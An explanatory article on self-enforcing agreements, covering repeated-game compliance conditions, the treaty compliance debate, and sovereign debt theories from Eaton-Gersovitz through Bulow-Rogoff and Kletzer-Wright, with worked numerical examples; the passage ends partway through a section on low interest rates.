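# Self-enforcing agreements in sovereign debt and treaties

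## What it takes for an agreement to enforce itself

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party prefers to keep at every moment, given how the others will respond, with no outside body to compel it. Most commercial contracts rely instead on external enforcement, which is compulsion by a third party. If a company stops paying its bank, a court can have officials seize what the company owns. Governments deal with one another and with their foreign lenders largely without external enforcement. If a government stops paying its bonds or observing a treaty, usually nobody can make it comply. Yet states repay most loans and keep many treaties, sometimes even when doing so hurts them. Economists, political scientists and international lawyers disagree about how much of this behavior is due to fear of what follows a breach.

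### Obligation without compulsion

Under sovereign immunity, the courts of one state do not try another state or take its property without its consent. In its older, absolute form, the rule kept creditors out of court altogether. The United States narrowed it by statute in 1976, and the United Kingdom in 1978. Both countries now let private parties sue a foreign state over its commercial dealings, which their courts take to include issuing bonds. Bond contracts also usually waive immunity. A bondholder can therefore often win a judgment against a government in default. Collecting the money is much harder, because most of a government's property is inside its own borders, and much of its property abroad (embassies, warships, central bank reserves) is still protected.

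Treaties have a similar gap in enforcement. Under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Article 27 adds that a party may not use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform. Neither article provides a way to force a party to comply, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, describes participation in a treaty as voluntary in two senses: no state has to join, and nobody can force a state that has joined to comply, although the law obliges it to. (Many treaties also let a party leave lawfully after giving notice.) Barrett concludes that a treaty meant to sustain cooperation must be self-enforcing. The law defines what counts as a breach,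 but whether a state gains from one depends on how the other parties respond.

### The basic condition

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) states that a party stops if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. In a later book chapter, also titled *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, Telser (1987) specifies that the parties themselves judge whether a violation has occurred, and that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement once it discovers one. No third party assesses damages or decides whether the violation was wilful or accidental.

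A party weighs the temptation, which is what it gains by breaking the agreement before the others respond, against everything it loses afterwards. It could lose access to new loans (the penalty in the Eaton-Gersovitz model of sovereign borrowing), low tariffs in a foreign market or a rival's restraint in building weapons. Because these losses come later, the party discounts them. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. If each period is a year and δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year counts as 9 today, and the same payoff two years away counts as 8.1.

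Suppose two states choose in each period whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In any single period, a state does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two states that met only once would both defect and receive 1 each.

Now let them meet indefinitely, and suppose that a single breach ends cooperation for good. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 in every period, or 3/(1 − δ) in present value. Breaking it yields 5 at once and 1 in every later period, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives the condition for the agreement to hold:

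3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

A state with a δ of 0.9 gets 30 from keeping the agreement and 14 from breaking it, so it complies. With a δ of 0.4, it gets 5 from keeping the agreement and about 5.7 from breaking it, so it cheats. Whether the agreement holds depends on the temptation to cheat as well as on patience. If the cheater's reward rises from 5 to 9 and the other payoffs stay the same, the agreement needs a δ of at least 3/4.

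The calculation assumes that the other side sees the breach at the end of the period and responds in the next one. Often it will not. The detection lag is the time between a breach and the other parties' response to it. If a breach stays hidden for k periods, counting the period in which it occurs, the cheater collects 5 in each of them and falls back to 1 only afterwards. The condition becomes

3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 1/2.

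When k is 1, this reduces to the earlier result. If a violation stays hidden for two periods, δ must be at least about 0.71. The minimum rises to about 0.87 for five periods and 0.93 for ten. So a state that would keep an agreement its partners can monitor closely may well break the same agreement when they cannot. This is the main reason negotiators spend so much effort on verification, the means of checking that another party complies.

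The discount factor also reflects a government's chance of staying in office, as well as its patience. A government that discounts the future at about 5 percent a year has a δ of 0.95. If it also expects a one-in-five chance each year of losing office, and cares about nothing after that, its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. This government would keep the agreement if a breach would stay hidden for two years, but not if it would stay hidden for three, because the threshold is then about 0.79.

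The formula depends on when the others respond, so a breach they notice but ignore has, in effect, an endless detection lag. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, suffered from both undetected and unanswered breaches. According to Robert Kaufman's study of the treaty, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom draw on in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held back any effective response to the ones that American officials knew of or suspected.

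### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

Permanent breakdown deters well in theory, but it hurts the victim as much as the offender. After the breach each state receives 1 per period although 3 is still available to both, so the offender can propose that they forget the matter, and the victim gains by agreeing. A state that foresees this has little reason to fear the punishment. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, made this objection precise. Under the usual test, a threat is credible if no party, acting alone, would want to abandon the punishment once it is due. Farrell and Maskin also ask whether the parties would agree to abandon it together, and a punishment is renegotiation-proof if they would not. Their minimum requirement, weak renegotiation-proofness, is that an agreement should never prescribe, after any history of play, a future that both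 parties like less than some other future that the same agreement prescribes.

The solution is a punishment that benefits the victim. In Farrell and Maskin's treatment of the prisoner's dilemma, the offender does penance by cooperating while the other side defects, after which both return to cooperation. With the payoffs used above, a penance of one period gives the offender 0 and the victim 5, so the victim has no reason to return early to cooperation, which gives 3. The offender gained 2 by cheating and loses 3 in the next period, so the threat deters when δ is at least 2/3. The offender must also be willing to accept the penance. Refusing would bring 1 at once instead of 0, but it would restart the penance and mean a loss of 3 a period later, so any δ above 1/3 is enough. Sufficiently patient players can therefore sustain every cooperative outcome of the prisoner's dilemma that the usual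 test allows. Cooperation is harder to sustain in some other situations. When two firms with identical costs compete on price, for example, they can sustain full collusion only if each gets nearly a third of the profits. Barrett points out that with three or more parties, the freedom to renegotiate may rule out full cooperation altogether, and that the severe penalties needed to deter large violations are also the ones that hurt the punishers most.

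### The dispute over compliance rates

The record of compliance probably cannot show whether fear of the consequences holds treaties together. The international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time", and other writers have repeated the line ever since. But Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, know of no evidence for it and doubt that anyone could provide any. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Chayes and Chayes think the opposite claim, that states break their word whenever it suits them, is just as untestable, and they treat both claims as background assumptions to be judged by their usefulness.

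Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply with treaties, and punishment plays a small part in their explanation. Governments have limited time for analysis, and following a rule takes less effort than reconsidering each decision. Negotiators spend years fitting a treaty to the interests of those who will live under it, and officials feel a sense of legal obligation. When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes argue, they are seldom deliberately defying the treaty. The text may be ambiguous. Of the many violations of arms control treaties with which the United States charged the Soviet Union, only the radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia seems to them indisputable. Or the state may lack the capacity to comply. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent depends on power companies and motorists,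 whom the government must first find a way to regulate. Some treaties also require social and economic changes that take years. If most breaches are like this, clearer drafting, technical help and consultation will do more good than sanctions.

Downs and colleagues, writing three years later, agree that compliance is generally good but argue that it tells us little about enforcement. States choose their treaties, and they will rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to violate. The article compares states to school orchestras. A board member who finds that an orchestra makes few mistakes after losing three quarters of its rehearsals may conclude that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestra has switched to easier music. The difficulty of the music corresponds to the depth of cooperation, or how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done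 without it. A shallow treaty creates almost no temptation to cheat, so even a weak punishment sustains it.

In one numerical example, two states with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 would each set tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5 percent, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating. The punishment needed lengthens quickly as the cuts deepen, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. Even the threat of permanent breakdown cannot support a cut deeper than about 37 percent.

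Downs and colleagues offer historical evidence that is suggestive but mixed. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze American and Soviet launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at roughly their existing numbers. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. The most telling case concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited what tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. It then required separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect, although the equipment was expensive. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. But inspectors can check for a tank far more easily than they can catch a discharge in mid-ocean,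 so detection and punishment improved together, and the case cannot separate their effects. The deep cuts in American and Soviet arsenals around 1990 fit the argument poorly, since those treaties had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues suggest that the collapse of the Soviet system may make the cuts look deeper than they were, but they admit that the question has no easy answer.

The two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Chayes and Chayes observe that parties who doubt the prospects for compliance may settle for a looser agreement, which is the selection effect. They also argue that a Soviet missile defence system built in breach of the treaty against such systems would have provoked a hostile reaction across the board and endangered cooperation for a long time. This is the kind of large future loss that the basic condition requires. The two camps still disagree mainly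 about whether demanding treaties can survive on management alone, and a high average rate of compliance with undemanding ones cannot settle that. The rate also leaves out every state that never joined or that withdrew. In a survey that Chayes and Chayes cite, Robert Keohane found only forty interesting cases in two hundred years of American foreign relations in which a commitment had become inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of whether to honour it, a number either side can cite in its favour. Sovereign debt is a harder test, because each payment that falls due is a specific sum the government would save, for the moment, by refusing to pay.

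## Loss of credit as the reason to repay, and the proof that it is not enough

The most obvious thing a government stands to lose by refusing to repay a loan is its next one. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, asked how much lending that prospect could support. Between 1972 and 1978, the long-term debt that 96 developing countries owed to private lenders had risen from $32 billion to $161 billion. After the last great wave of such lending, Latin American borrowers were in default on the interest of 77 percent of their dollar loans from Americans at the end of 1935. Lawsuits promised creditors little, and Eaton and Gersovitz thought it highly unlikely that any government would again use force to collect. They concluded that the fear of losing future credit can support loans up to a certain size, and many other economists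 adopted their approach. Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, then proved that this fear supports no lending at all if a country that defaults can still put its money in a foreign bank.

### How exclusion sets a credit ceiling

In the Eaton-Gersovitz model, a country borrows because its income fluctuates. It borrows after a crop failure and repays from the next good harvest. Nobody can force it to repay, but it knows that more crop failures will come and that lenders will never again lend to a country that has defaulted. A defaulter therefore lives in autarky, neither borrowing nor saving abroad and consuming only its own income. Autarky leaves the country worse off because an extra unit of consumption is worth more in a bad year than in a good one, so the country prefers steady consumption to consumption that rises and falls with its income.

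Suppose a country's income alternates between 12 in rich years and 8 in poor years. It borrows 2 in each poor year at 5 percent interest and repays 2.1 in the following rich year, so it consumes 10 in poor years and 9.9 in rich ones. Its utility (how well off it is) is the natural logarithm of its consumption, so a rise from 8 to 10 adds as much utility as a rise from 80 to 100. The country's yearly discount factor is β.

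In a rich year, with 2.1 due, the government can refuse and consume 12 instead of 9.9. It will also consume 12 in every later rich year, since it will have no debts. In every later poor year, however, it will consume 8 instead of 10. The two-year pattern repeats forever, so it is enough to compare one rich year and the poor year after it. The government repays if

ln 9.9 + β ln 10 ≥ ln 12 + β ln 8, which simplifies to β ≥ ln(12/9.9) / ln(10/8), or about 0.86.

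A more patient government than this repays, and a less patient one defaults at the first opportunity.

The same comparison limits the size of the loan. If the country borrows an amount L in each poor year, it repays as long as ln(12 − 1.05L) + β ln(8 + L) is at least ln 12 + β ln 8. As L grows, each extra unit adds less utility in poor years, and repaying it takes away more in rich ones. With a β of 0.9, the condition fails once L exceeds about 2.4. Lenders who understand the borrower will lend no more than this limit, which Eaton and Gersovitz call the credit ceiling.

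The ceiling rises with the swings in income, because a country whose income varies more would lose more under autarky. Throughout the table, average income is 10, β is 0.9 and the interest rate is 5 percent. The middle column shows how much the country would borrow in each poor year if it were bound to repay.

| Income in rich and poor years | Loan the country wants | Credit ceiling |
|---|---|---|
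| 11 and 9 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| 12 and 8 | 2.23 | 2.42 |
| 13 and 7 | 3.20 | 4.40 |

The first country is credit-constrained. It would like to borrow 1.25 and pay it back, but it cannot convince lenders that it will, so its freedom to default leaves it worse off. The other two can borrow all they want. A country's actual debt is the smaller of what it wants to borrow and what lenders will lend, which complicates any test of the theory. When Eaton and Gersovitz estimated what determined the debts of 45 developing countries in 1970 and 1974, they had to use a method that allowed for each country to be either constrained or unconstrained.

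Bankers did set such limits on lending. The American bank Morgan Guaranty introduced them for individual countries in the late 1960s. A higher interest rate cannot replace a limit, because a borrower who does not intend to repay does not care what the rate is. Eaton and Gersovitz observe that if the only penalty for default were a higher rate on the next loan, a defaulter would borrow more and default on that too.

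With perfectly predictable income and well-informed lenders, the ceiling on lending prevents default. If income is unpredictable, though, a country may have several poor years in a row and find its debts due while it is still poor, when default is most tempting. More variable income still makes exclusion from credit more painful, but it also makes such years more likely, so it could raise or lower the ceiling. Lenders can respond by lending very little, by accepting that some loans will fail and charging every borrower a premium, or by postponing repayment when they can tell bad luck from bad management.

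Later quantitative models develop the case in which some loans fail. Income is uncertain, and the government can borrow only by selling bonds that promise a fixed sum. The interest rate compensates lenders for the risk of default. If the safe rate is 5 percent and lenders put the chance of default at 10 percent, they will pay about 86 today for a promise of 100 next year, an interest rate of nearly 17 percent. Defaults occur mostly in recessions, when a fixed payment is hardest to afford and new loans have become expensive. Economists have used such models to reproduce much of Argentina's experience around its default of December 2001, including the rise in interest rates as output and consumption fell. But lost credit is only part of the penalty for default in these models. Exclusion from borrowing is temporary, and default also destroys some output directly. To match how often Argentina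 has defaulted, the modellers had to make that direct loss disproportionately large in good times. They also assumed that the government cannot save abroad while it is excluded.

### When exclusion is no threat

*The Pure Theory of Country Risk* (Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz, 1986) shows that the threat of losing credit can deter default only if the relationship between borrower and lenders has no known last date. If it had one, the country would not repay on that date, since it would have no future credit to protect, so lenders would make no loan that fell due then. The country would then have nothing to lose by defaulting on the date before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier date, back to the first loan.

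The country must also expect to need money again. One that borrows to build up its industry receives money for some years and then only pays it back. Once further investment at home earns no more than the interest rate, the country has no use for new loans, so it stops paying, and lenders who foresee this never lend. This is a problem for the theory, because a common argument is that poor countries will fear losing access to capital because they need it. Eaton and colleagues point out that a large benefit from borrowing today does not imply a large loss when borrowing stops. Fast growth similarly makes a country want to borrow against its future income, but it may also weaken the reason to repay, since a country that has become rich may not expect to borrow again.

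Lenders must also be willing to carry out the threat to cut off credit. In the Eaton-Gersovitz model they compete until they earn no profit on any loan, so turning a defaulter away costs them nothing. That makes refusal possible but does not explain why every lender would refuse. Eaton and colleagues suggest several reasons. The few large international banks deal with one another constantly and can punish one that lends to a defaulter. The country's present bankers know it best, so others may take their refusal as a warning. Seniority clauses, which put earlier lenders first in line for repayment, may also discourage new lenders, but only if courts will enforce those clauses between lenders.

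Sachs and Cohen (1982), in *LDC Borrowing with Default Risk* (LDC stands for less developed country), doubted that exclusion is permanent. After a default, creditors gain by accepting part of what they are owed and then lending again. The threat of permanent exclusion therefore has the weakness that Farrell and Maskin found in punishments that both sides would rather cancel. In the 12-and-8 example, the length of the exclusion determines whether a government with a β of 0.95 repays. It repays if a default would shut it out forever. If lenders eventually return, it repays only if it would first miss at least seven loans, one every second year, so lenders have to refuse it credit for about thirteen years. Sachs and Cohen also thought that default harms a country's trade as well as its credit, because much of foreign trade runs on short-term loans and creditors may seize goods that the country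 ships abroad.

### What a defaulter can do with the money

Default hurts the 12-and-8 country only because it then has to live on 8 in poor years. Eaton and Gersovitz recognized that a country can even out its consumption in other ways, such as building irrigation dams against drought, storing gold or investing abroad. They expected a defaulter to get little use out of foreign investments, because its creditors might confiscate them. Banks had recently impounded balances that the Iranian government held with them, to offset what it owed.

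Bulow and Rogoff object that this protection comes from the creditor's legal right to seize a deposit, and that this right, rather than reputation, makes the country repay. To isolate the effect of reputation, one has to assume that creditors can only refuse to lend, which leaves the defaulter free to save.

Suppose that in a rich year, with 2.1 due, the country defaults and deposits 1.905 of the money in a foreign bank at 5 percent. A year later the deposit has grown to 2, the amount the country would have borrowed, so the country consumes 10 as before. In the next rich year it owes nothing, deposits another 1.905 and consumes 10.095, and it can repeat this forever. If it had kept paying its lenders, it would have consumed 9.9 in every rich year and 10 in every poor one. Defaulting therefore raises its consumption by 0.195 in every rich year without reducing it in poor years.

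Default now gives the borrower at least as much in every year as repayment does, so neither its patience nor the logarithm matters. Even a government with a β of 0.99, which would repay in the first version of the example, defaults here. The defaulter gains about 0.098 per unit borrowed in every rich year, so it defaults on a loan of 0.1 as readily as on a loan of 2, and lenders who understand this do not lend at all.

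The country loses less by this than one might expect. If its first year is poor, it has to live on 8 that year. From its first rich year onward, it can deposit 1.905 and follow the same path as the defaulter, without ever having borrowed. Only the first loan gives it something its own savings could not, so the hope of later loans is a poor reason to repay the first.

The threat of losing credit can also fail when a government borrows to invest rather than to smooth consumption. Cole and Kehoe (1997), in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review*, analyze a government that needs one unit of capital every second year for a project that earns more than the interest rate. At 5 percent interest, it owes 1.05 when the project pays off. If it defaults and deposits 0.952, it has one unit ready when the next project begins, and it can finance every later project the same way. Cole and Kehoe observe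 that once the government has one unit in hand, a good relationship with its bankers is worth nothing to it.

### The proof in general form

In practice, a country's income does not alternate so regularly. Three bad years in a row may empty a savings account, while a lender who trusted the country might have kept lending. To cover such cases, Bulow and Rogoff let income vary at random and let the defaulter buy insurance as well as make deposits. They compare two kinds of contract.

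A reputation contract is an understanding, unenforceable in court, about what the country pays its lenders in each year t. The payment, Pₜ, can depend on everything that has happened so far and is negative in years when the lenders pay the country. If the country breaks the contract, the worst penalty is that nobody will ever make another reputation contract with it.

Under a cash-in-advance contract, the country pays an amount Aₜ now and receives Gₜ₊₁ a year later. The payout may depend on events, but it can never be negative, so the country never owes anything after its first payment. Deposits, treasury bills and shares all fit this description, as does an insurance policy with the premium paid in advance. A foreign investor will sell such a contract to anyone, including a known defaulter, as long as the expected payout equals the price plus interest at the market rate r:

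Eₜ(Gₜ₊₁) = (1 + r)Aₜ,

where Eₜ means the average over everything that might happen, as judged in year t.

The proof also uses two values. Wₜ is what the country's whole income y, from year t onward, would be worth on the world market, and Dₜ is the value of all the payments that it is to make under the reputation contract:

Wₜ = Eₜ[yₜ + yₜ₊₁/(1 + r) + yₜ₊₂/(1 + r)² + …]

Dₜ = Eₜ[Pₜ + Pₜ₊₁/(1 + r) + Pₜ₊₂/(1 + r)² + …]

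Bulow and Rogoff assume that W, the value of a country's future income, is finite. A country cannot pay out more than it will ever have, so its debt D can never exceed W. There is therefore a smallest fraction k, between 0 and 1, for which Dₜ never exceeds kWₜ. In the 12-and-8 example, W is about 211 in a rich year and the debt is 2.1, so k is just under 1 percent. The proof shows that k cannot be greater than zero, which means that reputation cannot support any debt.

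The country waits for a year s in which its debt is about as high as it ever gets relative to its future income. More exactly, it waits until

Dₛ ≥ k(Wₛ − yₛ),

so that the debt is at least k times the value of all income after the current year. In that year it stops paying its lenders. It buys a cash-in-advance contract instead, at a price of

Aₛ = Pₛ − [Dₛ − k(Wₛ − yₛ)].

The amount in square brackets is zero or more because of how the country chose the year. The contract therefore costs no more than the payment the country has just withheld.

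From the following year on, the contract pays Gₜ = kWₜ − Dₜ in each year t. This amount is never negative, because k is defined so that the debt never exceeds kWₜ. The payout is larger in years when the lenders would have helped the country, because Pₜ is then negative, which lowers Dₜ. The price is also fair. Next year's W averages (1 + r)(Wₛ − yₛ), because the current year's income drops out and the rest is one year nearer. Likewise, next year's D averages (1 + r)(Dₛ − Pₛ). Multiplying the first expression by k and subtracting the second gives an expected payout of (1 + r)Aₛ, as the investor requires.

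Each year the country collects its payout and buys a new contract for Aₜ = Pₜ + Gₜ − kyₜ, which pays out by the same rule. Its net spending is Aₜ − Gₜ, or Pₜ − kyₜ, compared with Pₜ under the reputation contract. It is no worse off in the year of the default, and in every later year, whatever happens, it has kyₜ more to consume. It would therefore break a contract that, by assumption, it always prefers to keep. The contradiction disappears only if k is zero. D can then never be positive, so lenders can never expect to receive more than they give.

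Under the general recipe, the 12-and-8 country buys a contract for about 1.98 in each rich year and collects about 2.08 in each poor year. It then consumes 10.02 in rich years and 10.08 in poor years, instead of 9.9 and 10. The recipe spreads the gain over all years in proportion to income, whereas the simple scheme above put it all into the rich years.

The country can afford the plan because of when it defaults. Insurance normally depends on both sides' promises to pay, and nobody trusts a defaulter's promise, so the defaulter has to put down enough cash in advance to cover the most it could lose. It gets this cash from the payments it no longer makes. Cole and Kehoe describe the same turning point in their simpler model. Once the present value of the debt has peaked, the country would on balance be paying its lenders from then on, and it can use that money to finance itself instead.

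### How much debt sanctions support

Governments do borrow abroad, so something other than a record of repayment must be sustaining the loans. Bulow and Rogoff's second theorem brings in direct sanctions, which are harm that creditors can do to a defaulter other than refusing new loans. Suppose that the sanctions cost the country πₜ in output in every year that it stands in default, and let Πₜ be the present value of all these losses from year t onward. The theorem states that

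Dₜ ≤ Πₜ.

The proof works like the first one, but with the penalties subtracted from both income and debt. Bulow and Rogoff treat any debt beyond the value of the penalties as reputation debt. The defaulter suffers the penalties, uses the rest of what it would have paid to buy insurance, and is better off unless the reputation debt is zero.

In the 12-and-8 example, sanctions that cost the country 0.1 a year, or 1 percent of its average income, have a present value of 2.1 at 5 percent interest, just enough to support the loan of 2 with interest. If the sanctions cost half as much, they support half the loan. A country that has never missed a payment can borrow no more than a notorious defaulter that is equally exposed to sanctions. Bulow and Rogoff add that the limit may be lower still, because a debtor can usually bargain with its creditors instead of accepting the penalty.

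The result returns the theory to the simplest model in *The Pure Theory of Country Risk*, in which a country borrows once and then either repays with interest or suffers a fixed penalty. Lenders will lend only as much as the penalty covers. Eaton and colleagues remark that without a penalty there would be no lending, rather than many broken contracts. The Eaton-Gersovitz model was meant to explain where the penalty comes from when creditors have no other way to punish default. If Bulow and Rogoff are right, the loss of future credit cannot be that penalty.

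One might reply that defaulters do find it hard to borrow. Bulow and Rogoff accept this but explain it differently. A country in default cannot freely use foreign banks and markets, because its old creditors may seize whatever it holds there. They can also hinder its trade, and Bulow and Rogoff suspect that the lost trade is the larger cost. They admit that the damage creditors can actually do is uncertain, and call the matter a gray area of Western law. (The losses that economists have measured after defaults are a separate question.)

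The two explanations have different implications. International loan contracts usually name the courts of a major creditor country. Lenders who rely on legal rights will insist on such courts, but lenders who relied only on a borrower's reputation would not care which country's courts had jurisdiction. Borrowers and creditors can also negotiate a settlement of legal claims, but they cannot negotiate a reputation, because it consists of what other lenders believe. Bulow and Rogoff point out that defaulters have historically had to settle old debts before they could borrow again.

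The choice between the explanations also affects policy. Some economists had warned that debt relief would hurt poor countries by ruining their reputation for repayment. Bulow and Rogoff reply that a country gains if it can persuade its creditors to forgive part of its debt, because lenders will not hold the forgiveness against it later. Decades afterward, in an article on how to restructure debts after the Covid pandemic, Rogoff still placed the question of why sovereigns repay at the root of the policy debate.

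### The assumptions behind the proof

In the version of *Sovereign Debt* printed in the *American Economic Review*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) claim the result for small countries "under fairly general conditions". The country only has to prefer more consumption to less, and lenders need to know nothing else about its preferences. The proof also assumes that foreign investors are risk-neutral, but Bulow and Rogoff regard this assumption as a convenience that they could easily drop.

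The assumption that future income has a finite value prevents a country from paying off every loan with a larger one forever, and it goes together with a positive interest rate. If the interest rate in the 12-and-8 example were zero, the country would deposit 2 to receive 2, and would consume 10 every year whether it defaulted or not. The country gains from default in that example only because it earns interest instead of paying it.

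The country must also be able to deal with many competing lenders. If its present bankers can serve it more cheaply than anyone else, it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. But if it fell out with them, it would lose only what it costs to move its business elsewhere, and Bulow and Rogoff doubt that this cost is large compared with most countries' debts.

The proof depends more on the defaulter's access to safe foreign assets. The bank that takes its deposit must return the money, and the courts in the bank's country must enforce this. The proof therefore assumes that the country can rely on promises made to it even though nobody can enforce its own. Cole and Kehoe note that earlier models had assumed, openly or tacitly, that a defaulter could not save. Bulow and Rogoff find such a ban inconsistent with the premise that creditors can only refuse to lend. Their objection holds against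 a legal ban, but it does not show that a bank would always find it worthwhile to honor its promises to a government that had cheated other banks. Some later ways around the theorem start from this gap.

The defaulter's insurance must also cover the same events as the reputation contract. Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck had proposed a model in which lenders can see what has happened to a country, but no court can verify it, so no insurance policy can cover it. Bulow and Rogoff doubt that many events are obvious to a huge pool of potential lenders yet impossible to write into a contract. They add that many of the shocks that hit a small country also move prices elsewhere. A commodity exporter can insure itself against a fall in the world price, and even the weather is often similar across countries. Seasonal swings in income are predictable and need no verification. These replies are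 convincing for a copper exporter but less so for a country whose main risk is civil war. Bulow and Rogoff concede that the available assets may not match a country's risks perfectly, but argue that if the match is close, reputation can support only a limited amount of debt. This is a weaker claim than that reputation can support none.

Bulow and Rogoff are most tentative about private information. If investors can observe a country's output but not how much it has invested, a default might lead them to suspect that its economy is in poor shape and to charge more to insure it. The first theorem does not directly cover this case. The outcome depends on what investors infer from a default, and because default is never supposed to happen in the theory, almost any inference is allowed. Bulow and Rogoff conjecture that their reasoning still applies but leave the question to further research. They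 also doubt that it matters much in practice, since a typical government probably knows little about its economy that its major lenders do not.

A default may also damage a country's standing outside the credit market, for instance by setting off a trade war. Bulow and Rogoff answer that their second theorem covers this case, because the country can then borrow only up to the cost of the trade war. Cole and Kehoe dispute the claim that lending must rest on direct sanctions, since here the threat of lost cooperation elsewhere supports the loan. Bulow and Rogoff deny only that a good record of repaying foreign loans helps a small country borrow abroad, not that reputation plays a part in international relations. They were less categorical in their companion paper, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, which treats repayment as the outcome of bargaining. There they wrote that reputation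 and sanctions probably each have some validity as explanations.

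## How repayment can be sustained without courts or sanctions

Bulow and Rogoff proved that a country will not repay a loan just to protect its credit if it can save safely abroad at a fixed, positive interest rate. Economists who thought that reputation supports lending therefore had to reject one of the proof's assumptions. They have questioned whether a bank would return a defaulter's deposit, whether the interest rate would stay fixed, whether only lenders care about a default, whether savings can replace everything a lender provides, and whether foreigners still hold the debt when it falls due. Each objection implies something different about which governments can borrow and what follows a default.

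### Banks that cannot bind themselves

In Bulow and Rogoff's model, a defaulter gets its deposit back because a court would make the bank return it. Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, model lending without such a court. No government, bank or other lender can bind itself to a future payment, and nobody can store goods. Each side pays only when the relationship is worth more to it than the money. Lending still continues if the parties are patient enough.

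When a borrower misses a payment, its lender stops paying too. This moratorium ends as soon as the borrower makes a payment that restarts the relationship on terms that give the lender all the gains from it. The borrower is then no better off than under autarky, and if it refuses to make the payment, the moratorium continues.

Suppose the 12-and-8 country and its lenders all have a discount factor β of 1/1.05, or about 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 percent. The country used to receive 2 in each poor year and repay 2.1 in each rich one. Now it refuses to pay the 2.1 and consumes 12. In the following poor year it gets no loan and consumes 8. In the next rich year it can restart lending by paying about 2.15. From then on it receives only about 1.85 in each poor year and pays about 2.15 in each rich one, so it consumes about 9.85 every year. For this country, that is worth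 exactly as much as alternating between 12 and 8 forever, so it loses as much as it would from permanent exclusion even though it misses only one loan.

Both sides would rather cancel permanent exclusion, but lenders would not want to cancel a moratorium followed by new terms. They profit from the new terms, whereas competition previously held them to breaking even. After lending restarts, the country's consumption is already steady, so any change that helped the country would make the lenders worse off. Lenders would not profit from lending during the moratorium either, because the new terms already take as much as the country will be willing to pay in later years. Lenders can be punished in a similar way. If a lender withholds a loan that is due, the borrower pays that lender nothing until the lender makes a payment that gives the borrower the whole gain.

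A rival lender could still undermine the punishment by offering the defaulter a fresh start. Kletzer and Wright's remedy is to "cheat the cheater". When the rival's loan falls due, the original lender offers to restart the old relationship for a smaller payment than the country owes the rival. The country accepts, and the rival gets nothing. A rival who foresees this does not lend. The savings plan behind the no-lending theorem fails for a similar reason, since a bank that took the defaulter's deposit would keep it if nobody could make the bank return it.

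These agreements require considerable patience. Kletzer and Wright calculate the minimum discount factor, β, for a country whose output varies by 4 percent, the Latin American average in the 1980s. If the country is strongly averse to risk (a coefficient of 4, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility), β must exceed 0.92 for any smoothing of consumption and reach 0.96 for complete smoothing. With a coefficient of 3, the thresholds are 0.955 and 0.978. A government whose fear of losing office lowers its effective discount factor to 0.76 would fall far short.

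The model predicts lending but no insurance. A lender may reduce a repayment to nothing, but it will not send money that it does not expect to recover. Kletzer and Wright see this pattern in the simple short-term loans, often renegotiated, that make up most finance for developing countries. The written contract mainly lets other lenders know who is lending to whom, so that they stay away until the borrower has settled. It would count against the explanation if new lenders regularly lent to governments that had not settled and were repaid, or if defaulters could use foreign deposits freely. The model's symmetry is doubtful in the case of deposits, because a court can make a bank in London or New York return a depositor's money. If the defaulter's old creditors can seize the deposit first, repayment again depends on the law.

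In a 1995 article, as they recall in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review*, Cole and Kehoe traced the disagreement to a defaulter's ability to save. Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2006) point out in *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* that Cole and Kehoe also found that debt can exist once nobody can commit. In that version, a default by any participant ends all lending, and the interest rate is set outside the model. Hellwig and Lorenzoni instead let the interest rate adjust and need no collective punishment.

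### Low interest rates and debt that rolls over

In the 12-and-8 example, the gain from default shrinks as the interest rate falls and becomes a loss when the rate is negative. The table shows the country's consumption in rich years if it borrows 2 in each poor year and repays, and if it instead defaults and saves enough to have an extra 2 in each poor year. In poor years it consumes 10 either way.

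| Interest rate | Rich-year consumption if it repays | Rich-year consumption if it defaults and saves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 9.90 | 10.10 |
| 2 percent | 9.96 | 10.04 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| −2 percent | 10.04 | 9.96 |

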